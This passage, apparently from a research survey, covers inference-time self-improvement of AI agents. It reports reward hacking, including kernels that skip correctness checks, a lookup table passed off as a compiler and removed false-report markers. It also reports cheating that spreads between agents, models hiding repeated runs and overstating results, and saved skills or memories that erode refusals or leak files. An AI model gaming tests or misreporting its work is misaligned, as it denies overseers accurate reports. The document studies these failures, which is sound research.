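The version with random ratings resembles a permuted-score control because the optimizers still rewrote one another, but their ratings no longer reflected their results. This version did about as well as the human-designed optimizer, so rewriting alone brought little benefit. On circle packing, the fixed pool did as well as the full system, which suggests that variety among the optimizers was enough for that problem.

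The fifth row is the most direct test of recursion. Liu and colleagues replaced the human-designed optimizer in OpenEvolve with the best evolved one and started the search again. It did better on both problems in the table but worse on the Heilbronn triangle problem. The table does not include the Escher-Loop run needed to develop that optimizer. They studied improvement only within individual problems, so the optimizer may have picked up methods that suit one problem instead of becoming better at searching in general.

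### Do the gains carry over to new tasks and models?

Self-improvement is more useful if a change helps beyond the tasks that produced it. Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM's best agents with other models and on the benchmark the search had not used. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
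| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 30.7% on that benchmark, and the one evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well. But the Polyglot agent lost most of its improvement when tested on SWE-bench.

The text-classification harness from Lee and colleagues averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, against 70.2% for Agentic Context Engineering and 67.0% for a prompt without examples. Another harness looked up solved problems to help with olympiad mathematics. It raised average accuracy across five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, and four of those models were not used in the search for the harness. An ordinary keyword search for similar problems reached 37.5%, so the automated design added only 1.3 points.

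A harness can also help one model more than another. A 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, which *Harness Self-Evolution* summarizes, found that a model's ability to write useful harness updates is separate from its ability to benefit from them. Neither reliably follows from how well the model already does the tasks.

### Do they compound?

Gains that last and transfer can add up, but compounding means that earlier gains make later ones larger or easier to get. Suppose the first round improves an agent by g points and each later round achieves r times the gain of the one before. After n rounds, the total is

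```
g(1 + r + r² + ... + rⁿ⁻¹) = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)
```

for r other than 1. If g is 10 points and r is 0.5, the total approaches 20 points and never passes it, even though every round brings an improvement. If r is 0.9, the limit is 100 points. The gains accelerate only if r is greater than 1, and on a benchmark they must eventually slow down because no agent can score above 100%.

A better improver raises r, but the remaining improvements usually get harder to find, which lowers r. Comparing the DGM with a version whose editor was fixed shows the first effect, but not that r was above 1. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. One run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

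The frozen model also limits what a harness can achieve. Lee and colleagues list success rates on TerminalBench-2 that vary with the harness from 58.0% to 81.8% for agents with Opus 4.6, and from 13.9% to 37.6% for agents with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Even the best Haiku result is about 20 points below the worst Opus result.

Further rounds can also make an agent worse. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from a group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes clinical systems that got worse as they tried to improve themselves, in ways that standard measures missed.

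Newer systems try to make improvements more likely to build on each other. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform as a group, since an agent with a modest score may still lead to good ones. Hyperagents goes further than the DGM by making the procedure for changing the agent editable too, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits Hyperagents with gains in several domains.

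*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from September, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. It concludes that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". The results from the DGM and Escher-Loop fit that conclusion, because both give some evidence of a better improver, but only on tasks with automatic scores and with parts of the search designed and kept fixed by people.

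### Epoch AI's test of invention

Improving an agent's tools is easier than inventing a better way to build AI systems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of the harder task by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training, and run experiments to show that it beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

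The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and after similar amounts of time the share was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

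Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually make a useless method look better, which is the same effect as picking the luckiest of many harnesses. The records show that both models recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. Both models also presented their methods as more original than they were.

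SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO, without crediting the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye report that no model matched the original result, even when the researchers provided the paper. Progress was therefore limited by the models' ability to implement a known idea, as well as to find a new one.

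The test covers only one invention, and SDPO is a high standard because researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked. But other evidence points the same way. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several new models a research task with a clear score. The models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies. It accepts that agents now make progress on research tasks whose results are easy to verify, but points out that such tests cover only narrow tasks.

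### The case for faster progress

People who expect faster progress can point out that agents can speed up research without inventing new methods, because much of the work is writing code, running experiments and fixing faults. Agents are improving at all of these. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents as speeding up AI research, although their performance is still uneven. Despite their negative result, Owen and Bye also call progress exceptionally fast and note that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

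In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organization that tests AI abilities, reports a small experiment. People had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast, reaching in about 4.4 hours what the others reached in eight. Because people took part throughout, the experiment shows that the newer model is a better assistant but doesn't test whether an agent can improve itself.

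According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote in June that full recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that designs its own successor without human help, had not happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes the loop behind this concern, in which more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. According to the primer, progress could slow down as well as speed up.

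That loop mostly relies on training, so it falls outside inference-time self-improvement. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model called Luna, changing its weights. Karpathy's autoresearch and the methods in Epoch AI's test also change the weights of the model being trained. TTT-Discover normally trains its model during the search, but Lee and colleagues used only the part that works without training. STOP, ADAS, the DGM, Meta-Harness, Self-Harness and Escher-Loop all keep the model frozen.

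The two kinds of improvement can still reinforce each other. Lee and colleagues think Meta-Harness became practical only with the better coding agents of early 2026, so each new model could improve the search without any change to the search's design. A newer model can also benefit from a harness that an older one wrote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the DGM's edits, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from them, solving 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks compared with 50.0% for the older model.

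## What happens when the score is only a stand-in for the goal?

In circle packing, the evaluator measures the goal itself, which is to make the total radius of the circles as large as possible. For most software, the evaluator measures something narrower, such as how many of 50 tests a program passes. The loop can then raise the score without making the program better at its job. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by removing the markers that exposed false reports.

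Reward hacking is best known from reinforcement learning, but a frozen model can end up in the same place through its context alone.

### How a shortcut takes hold in the context

Suppose an optimizer model is trying to speed up a program. Its legitimate edits make the program up to 1.3 times as fast. One attempt in 50 skips part of the work in a way that the tests miss, and appears to run ten times as fast. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one takes this shortcut is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If one does, the evaluator will rank it first.

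Best-of-N sampling can also select an attempt that scores well by using a shortcut, but a feedback loop then puts that attempt in the next prompt as the example to build on. Later attempts will probably keep the shortcut, so the share of attempts that use it may rise from 2% to well over half without any change to the model's weights.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, showed that repeated feedback can lead a model to game its score. They gave OpenAI models tasks in which they could score highly only by being dishonest, for example by making an unfinished checklist look complete. After each low score, the software showed the model its reward and prompted it to reflect on how to do better. GPT-4o mini never gamed the checklist task in 10,000 independent attempts but did so in 2% of 512 runs with reflection, so more attempts alone can't explain the difference.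 For the other models, the share rose from almost zero to as much as 97%.

The 97% is weak evidence about ordinary work, because the researchers used tasks that no honest answer could pass. In many runs, the model also seemed to be trying to finish the checklist rather than to deceive anyone. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini changed the code that calculated its reward unless the researchers had first trained it on such tasks.

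Newer models still have the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings and found that every model gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of them. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the average rate in all but one evaluation. Training therefore affects how readily a model takes shortcuts, even if its weights stay frozen during the optimization loop.

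### Fast kernels that skipped the check

A score can rise without a real gain for several reasons:

- **Exploiting a flawed evaluator:** the program gets credit for work it did not do, for example by reading a stored answer.
- **Overfitting to visible tests:** the tests are correct but cover only part of the job, and the program works only on that part.
- **Following wrong feedback:** the evaluator marks a correct answer as wrong, and the model spoils the answer to satisfy it.

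Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, ran into a flawed evaluator in early 2025. Its system used an evolutionary loop to write kernels, small programs that run a neural network's basic calculations on a graphics processor. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times over PyTorch, a standard software library, and up to 381 times for certain operations.

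Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing answers from a previous PyTorch run. But after the announcement, outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In some cases, this let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Sakana apologized and said it would revise the paper.

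The follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), shows how much such flaws can matter. The team ran a new version of its system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public collection of kernel problems. The average speed-up was 3.13 times on all the tasks and 1.49 times after the team excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels that relied on loopholes appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster.

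Other widely used benchmarks have had similar flaws. *Veritas* (2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task. It worked because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify. A loop that rewarded only the score would not have penalized the exploit, though agents with high scores did not necessarily use it.

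### Gains that disappeared in realistic use

The most direct evidence on feedback loops comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the company Weco AI, gave each task a public score, which guided the search, and a private score, which the agent never saw. They counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not. They later reprinted the full paper with *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark.

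The study used 43 tasks from KernelBench. The public score was the speed of the kernel by itself. The private score was the training speed of a complete neural network that used the kernel. A kernel counted as a hack if it was faster alone but made training no faster, or if the private test failed to run.

The other ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a set of problems about scheduling, packing and graphs. Their public score covered a limited number of test cases, and the private score covered the full set.

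Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran three times on every task, for 100 steps per run. In 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results, the public score improved but the private score did not. This happened with every model, at rates of 70.5% to 84.0% on KernelBench and 33.3% to 55.7% on ALE-Bench in the standard version of the loop.

On KernelBench, reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 search steps to 57.8% after 100. In the abstract, Zhao and colleagues call these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but elsewhere they describe them as the gap between the share of tasks with public success and the share with real success. The second description may explain why the 100-step figure is lower than the overall rate of 73.8%.

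Zhao and colleagues think the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly select shortcuts. The data fit that account, but a longer search also gives candidates more chances to get a lucky public score. All the versions they tested used the same kind of search, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from shortcuts in the context and how much from having more candidates.

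The researchers also tried self-critique, in which the model reviewed the search history at certain points and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it decided that it was, the software added a warning to later prompts. The table shows the percentage of results that counted as hacking.

| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
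| After 10% of steps, chosen at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best public score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing new best scores helped most on KernelBench and did worst on ALE-Bench. Reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% did not, which is hard to explain, so the 15% result may not hold up in another experiment. The ALE-Bench figures come from only ten problems, so small differences there are unreliable.

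Reward hacking can fall even when agents are selected by their scores. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured reward hacking on kernel tasks not used for selection. The rate was 55% for the first agent, 39% for a later one and 32% for the latest, compared with 39% for a human-designed agent. The study does not identify which changes to the code caused the fall.

### Does every such case count as hacking?

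Not everything in the 73.8% is cheating. Suppose one operation takes up 1% of the time needed to train a network. A legitimate kernel that makes this operation twice as fast shortens training by only 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide. If the measured training speed does not improve, the kernel counts as a hack, even though it delivers the speedup the agent was supposed to achieve in the public test.

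A kernel that disables gradients runs faster because it leaves out information the network needs for training. Zhao and colleagues give this as an example of an exploit, along with kernels that work only for a few input sizes. Their hacking rate does not separate such exploits from legitimate kernels with no wider benefit. On ALE-Bench, they use "hacking" for what programmers would normally call overfitting.

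METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) covers narrower behaviour, such as changing the tests, obtaining the scoring code's answer, or exploiting other loopholes in the task. In one example, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast kernel, but its program searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that.

What researchers count as hacking also depends on how they detect it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Stored answers and ordinary bugs both fail a hidden test, but a judge that reads the code can tell them apart.

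MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports many cases from this year that appear "deliberate and premeditated". But the 73.8% is better read as the share of results whose gains did not carry over to realistic use, which is a serious problem whether or not the model intended it.

### Programs that work only in parts

*SpecBench* tests the same problem on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a written specification and a set of tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combine the features. For a database, separate visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query.

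For a program c, the measure is

```
gap(c) = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed
```

All the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In the bad cases (the 90th percentile), the gap between the two scores grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and some short programs also had large gaps. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines.

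The search can favour a hack, as it did in one run where an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. At one point the agent had a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained no compiler and instead recognized each test program and looked up the expected output in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it over the real compiler.

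Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and the parts did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had created.

Longer searches did not close the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced it from 35 to 9 points on a database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. The added tests help if the agent can build the combined features but had no reason to try.

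The gap partly measures difficulty. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent may fail the hidden tests because it lacks skill. This would also help explain why weaker models had larger gaps. However, a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

A gap can also appear when nobody is gaming the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, using a well-known set of tests separate from *SpecBench*. The compiler passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In almost all the failures, it accepted an invalid program. The tests used to develop it contained only valid programs.

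### When the feedback is wrong

Visible tests can also contain mistakes. In the *COBALT* experiments, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each of 184 programming problems. A correct program would then fail both tests. After every attempt, the software showed the model one failing test, which could be either correct or swapped.

All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote fewer correct programs as the rounds went on. Most dropped furthest after the first round of feedback. Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it had improved from round to round when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit the latest test, then change it back when a correct test appeared.

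Few of these failures looked like cheating. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify them, and its labels matched theirs on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, the most common failure was "semantic drifting", which accounted for 40% to 70% of the errors. The model treated the incorrect test as a sign that it had misread the problem and began to solve a different one. Inserting the expected answer directly into the code was relatively rare.

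Chen and colleagues call all of this in-context reward hacking, but "misplaced trust" may be a better description, because a programmer normally wants a model to revise its code when a test fails. One wrong test could outweigh a clear description of the problem, which also fits Akke and colleagues' finding that models react too strongly to new evidence.

### When the same model writes and judges

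A loop can also produce its own bad feedback. In an early study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite 23 college application essays five times each to improve them. The same model also judged the essays, scoring them from 1 to 10 and suggesting changes. Human readers scored every version by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier ones.

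When GPT-3.5 both rewrote the text and judged it, the scores it gave rose well above those from human readers. On the final rewrite, the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. The readers thought only grammar and punctuation kept improving.

A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and no history, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation was not simply due to GPT-3.5 being a poor judge. It also depended on how many earlier rounds the judge and author could see. When both saw the same number, the scores drifted away from human opinion. When one saw more than the other, the remaining difference from human scores could have been due to chance.

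The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and human scores for its later essays rose. Pan and colleagues suggested that stronger models might be less susceptible. Later work only partly supports this, because more capable models still overrate their own work when they write the tests.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs to play five Atari video games. Over ten rounds, each model could edit both its playing program and the tests it used to judge that program. The researchers measured real performance separately, under slightly different conditions (for instance, the game sometimes repeated the previous action). They call the difference between the model's own score and its real performance the "verifier-deployment gap".

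All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect 1.00 on every game, with these results:

| Game | Random play | GPT-5.5's program |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 271.8 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 879.0 |

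The count of 15 slightly overstates how bad the failures were, because six of them were in Pong, where random play scores barely above the minimum of −21. The models also could not know how the conditions would change, so some loss of performance was to be expected. But that does not explain why a program that scores nothing at Seaquest has a perfect self-score.

Some models never found a good strategy and wrote tests that were too easy to reveal this. Others found a good strategy but later replaced it with a worse one. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek V4 Flash's program reached a real score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-score stayed near 1.00 throughout, so the model had no sign that its program was getting worse. Both failures can happen without any intention to cheat, because a model that misunderstands the game can write the same misunderstanding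 into its tests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams often read each other's results, so one agent's shortcut can become part of another's context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, all running on models with fixed weights. Each programming problem had one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to write code for specific tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. "Cheating" is a more accurate word here than in the KernelBench study, because an agent that passed the faulty test had usually broken an explicit rule.

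Among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna that worked alone, 7% cheated. Telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be labelled "accepted" greatly increased cheating. Of the 68 single agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that weren't and that worked in teams with no earlier work to read.

Vaid then placed other agents' solutions in a shared record. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

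| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

In one condition, agents saw the accepted cheat recorded as their own earlier attempt, which closely resembles an ordinary feedback loop. Of these 84 agents, 72 cheated, compared with all 84 when the same code appeared as a teammate's work.

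Vaid found evidence both that the accepted label works as permission and that the code shows agents how to pass. When the record included a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%, which is still far above the rate for agents working alone. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway, so a rejected cheat can still serve as a working example if it stays in the context.

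The habit of cheating carried over to new problems, but mostly within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

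These rates come from tasks that no honest agent could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often cheating would start or spread among agents doing ordinary work. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

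## What does this change for the oversight of deployed agents?

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests what it can do and how it responds to harmful requests. The results describe one set of weights, in one harness, at one time. The snapshot-testing problem is that an agent that rewrites its own notes, tools or instructions may behave differently a month later, even with the same weights and no new release.

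If an agent's memory, tools or workflow (the order in which it calls models and tools) changes after testing, customers may use a version that nobody tested. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that safety checks are needed at every update and again when the agent reuses what it saved.

The more agents change, the more serious the problem is. Their abilities can change a lot, as the wide range of TerminalBench-2 results for a single model showed. Developers can make these changes less surprising by testing with a strong harness. The contents of an agent's memory are harder to anticipate because they depend on tasks and feedback the agent has not yet received.

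### Experience that weakens refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of harmful changes caused by an agent's own self-improvement. In one experiment, a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. The researchers asked it to write harmful code before and after these rounds. It refused 99.4% of the requests before, and 54.4% afterward with the saved strategies in its context. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeeded, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

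*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for the same effect. The agents saved experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household. The researchers tested them on three sets of harmful tasks before and after they had saved this experience. The attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by between 1.8 and 14 points.

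The researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length to rule out an effect of prompt length alone. The table shows attack success rates on BrowserART, a set of harmful web tasks, for agents that kept adding experience as they worked.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
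| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the experience must have caused most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour and found that the saved experience mostly showed how to complete a task and rarely when to refuse one. Giving the agent more pieces of experience at a time made it less safe, even though each piece was harmless.

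Some of the drop in safety came from a gain in skill. In 39% of Claude's cases in the simulated household, the experience mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. Formatting errors had previously kept it from finishing the harmful task. A test of an unskilled agent can therefore make it look safer than it will be after some practice.

The attack success rate rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. When the memory also contained refusals of harmful tasks, the agents became safer but began to refuse harmless requests. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, which updates the harness with safety lessons and later trains the model on them. So self-improvement can make an agent safer if its designers select for safety as well as success.

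### Sudden changes

Safety can also collapse after a single event. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the agent suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. A company that tested this agent only at round 50 would have seen no sign of the problem.

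In a related test, seven models received records of past sales, customer service, medical and finance cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models followed the harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases when they had the records, and never without them. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the result shows that models copy a bad habit from memory, but not how often an agent would develop one in real use.

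Telling the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the rate to 51.4%. The same advice raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Saved skills, tools and workflows

Many agents now save skills, written procedures for tasks they expect to meet again. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skill can carry harm from one task to another. For example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when programmers save their work) that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to keep this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks on a new computer, and the agent installs the one that leaks the files.

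To measure this, the researchers ran 25 series of 21 tasks. In each series, blocks of three malicious tasks alternated with blocks of three harmless ones, and the agent updated its skills after every block. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session. Only the skills carried over from one task to the next, so any new harm at the end had to come from the skills.

The study covered 21 combinations of an agent and a method for writing skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session and 15 then caused harm. On average, the agents caused harm in 13.1% of the final tasks, while agents that saved no skills almost never did. In 15 of the 21 combinations, the skills also helped the agent complete more of the harmless tasks during the learning phase, so a company that looked only at performance would probably have kept them.

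When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the rate of harm fell to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience makes agents less safe, because they measured how willing agents were to carry out harmful requests, while the 1.5% is how often agents caused harm when the request was harmless.

The 13.1% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious and all the agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Mao and colleagues also report that, for two combinations, harm rose from 16.0% before any malicious task to 35.3% after only three. The size of that increase is uncertain, because the 16.0% starting point does not fit the near-zero rate for agents without skills.

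Tools can cause problems when an agent reuses them in a new setting. One agent in Shao and colleagues' study wrote a tool for finding personal details in customer data, then reused it in a second task on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can help identify patients. Across 25 tests and eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The study did not include agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behavior came from reuse.

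A change of workflow had one of the largest effects. Shao and colleagues let a search method improve an agent's workflow for 20 rounds, using only the agent's scores on programming tasks. The share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow made three independent attempts, then combined them into one answer. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which was also the most harmful one when the request was to write malicious software.

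Evaluators have begun to test for changes of this kind. *MemEvoBench* (2026) covers 36 types of risk from contaminated memory in seven domains. *SEABench* (2026) tests for unsafe behaviour that develops without an attacker, in agents whose users can give instructions and feedback but cannot edit the memory directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes memory and tools that drift in a broader assessment of risks from advanced models. All three are tests by researchers, and there is still little evidence about how much commercial agents change in use.

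### Who controls the loop

The company that tested the model may have no control over what an agent saves. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, MiniMax supplied the model, four other organizations supplied the agents, and most of the methods for creating skills came from separate research projects. In a real company, employees would supply the tasks.

Sometimes a single organization controls the whole process, as when Google uses AlphaEvolve on its own data centres. A business that offers an agent to its customers or staff (a deployer) may keep one memory for all of them, so one person's request affects another's results. Users can also run the optimization loop themselves, as Woolf did to speed up Rust code. Rules that apply only to the model's developer would not cover many of these changes.

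If the model runs on the developer's servers, any memory or skill that the harness puts in the context window passes through those servers, and the developer could still in principle check it, subject to privacy rules and contracts. If the user has downloaded the weights, only the user sees it.

People outside these companies can also use feedback loops to search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, so passing a fixed set of tests does not show that a model will resist an attacker who keeps trying.

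### Can people read the changes?

The best counter-argument is that an agent with a frozen model stores its improvements as text and code. People can read these, compare versions line by line and restore an older one. They can't read or compare billions of changed weights in the same way. On this view, self-improvement outside the weights is easier to oversee than further training.

There is good evidence that people can find problems by inspecting what an agent has saved. The refund that changed the customer-service agent's behaviour could be identified from its logs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive preserved the edit that removed the markers for false reports. Anyone who opened the supposed compiler could see that it was a lookup table. Removing saved state also seems to work, because Zhao and colleagues' agents were about as safe as before when their experience was removed from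 the prompt. But removal cannot undo a leak or a payment that has already happened, and it discards useful lessons.

Reading an optimized prompt sometimes reveals what the optimization loop is exploiting. One prompt in Melcer and colleagues' study told the model that logic puzzles always have a definite answer, which a reader who knew the puzzles would recognize as false. But harmless-looking text can have harmful effects. The prompts that led Fish and colleagues' agents to charge high prices never mentioned collusion. GEPA made a model fail at mathematics with trivia about honey and dolphins, which looks odd but not dangerous. The workflow that almost stopped an agent from refusing harmful requests contained no instruction to be less careful. Reading the text is therefore more useful for catching bad instructions than bad effects, which only show up when someone runs the agent.

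Unsafe skills can also look legitimate. Mao and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how legitimate the unsafe step in each skill would look to a reviewer. Average ratings for the different combinations ranged from 3.0 to 4.2. People might be better or worse at spotting these steps than the ratings suggest.

Agents can also produce far more records than a person can read, as in the Meta-Harness experiments, so companies will probably have to use models as reviewers. These miss things too. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the projects. When the researchers told it to check for safety first, it refused 69.0%, but still let through almost a third. Mao and colleagues also tested automatic checks on skills, which reduced harm in the new session from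 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent then completed fewer of its harmless tasks.

### Rules based on training compute

Lawmakers have often used training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, from 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶.

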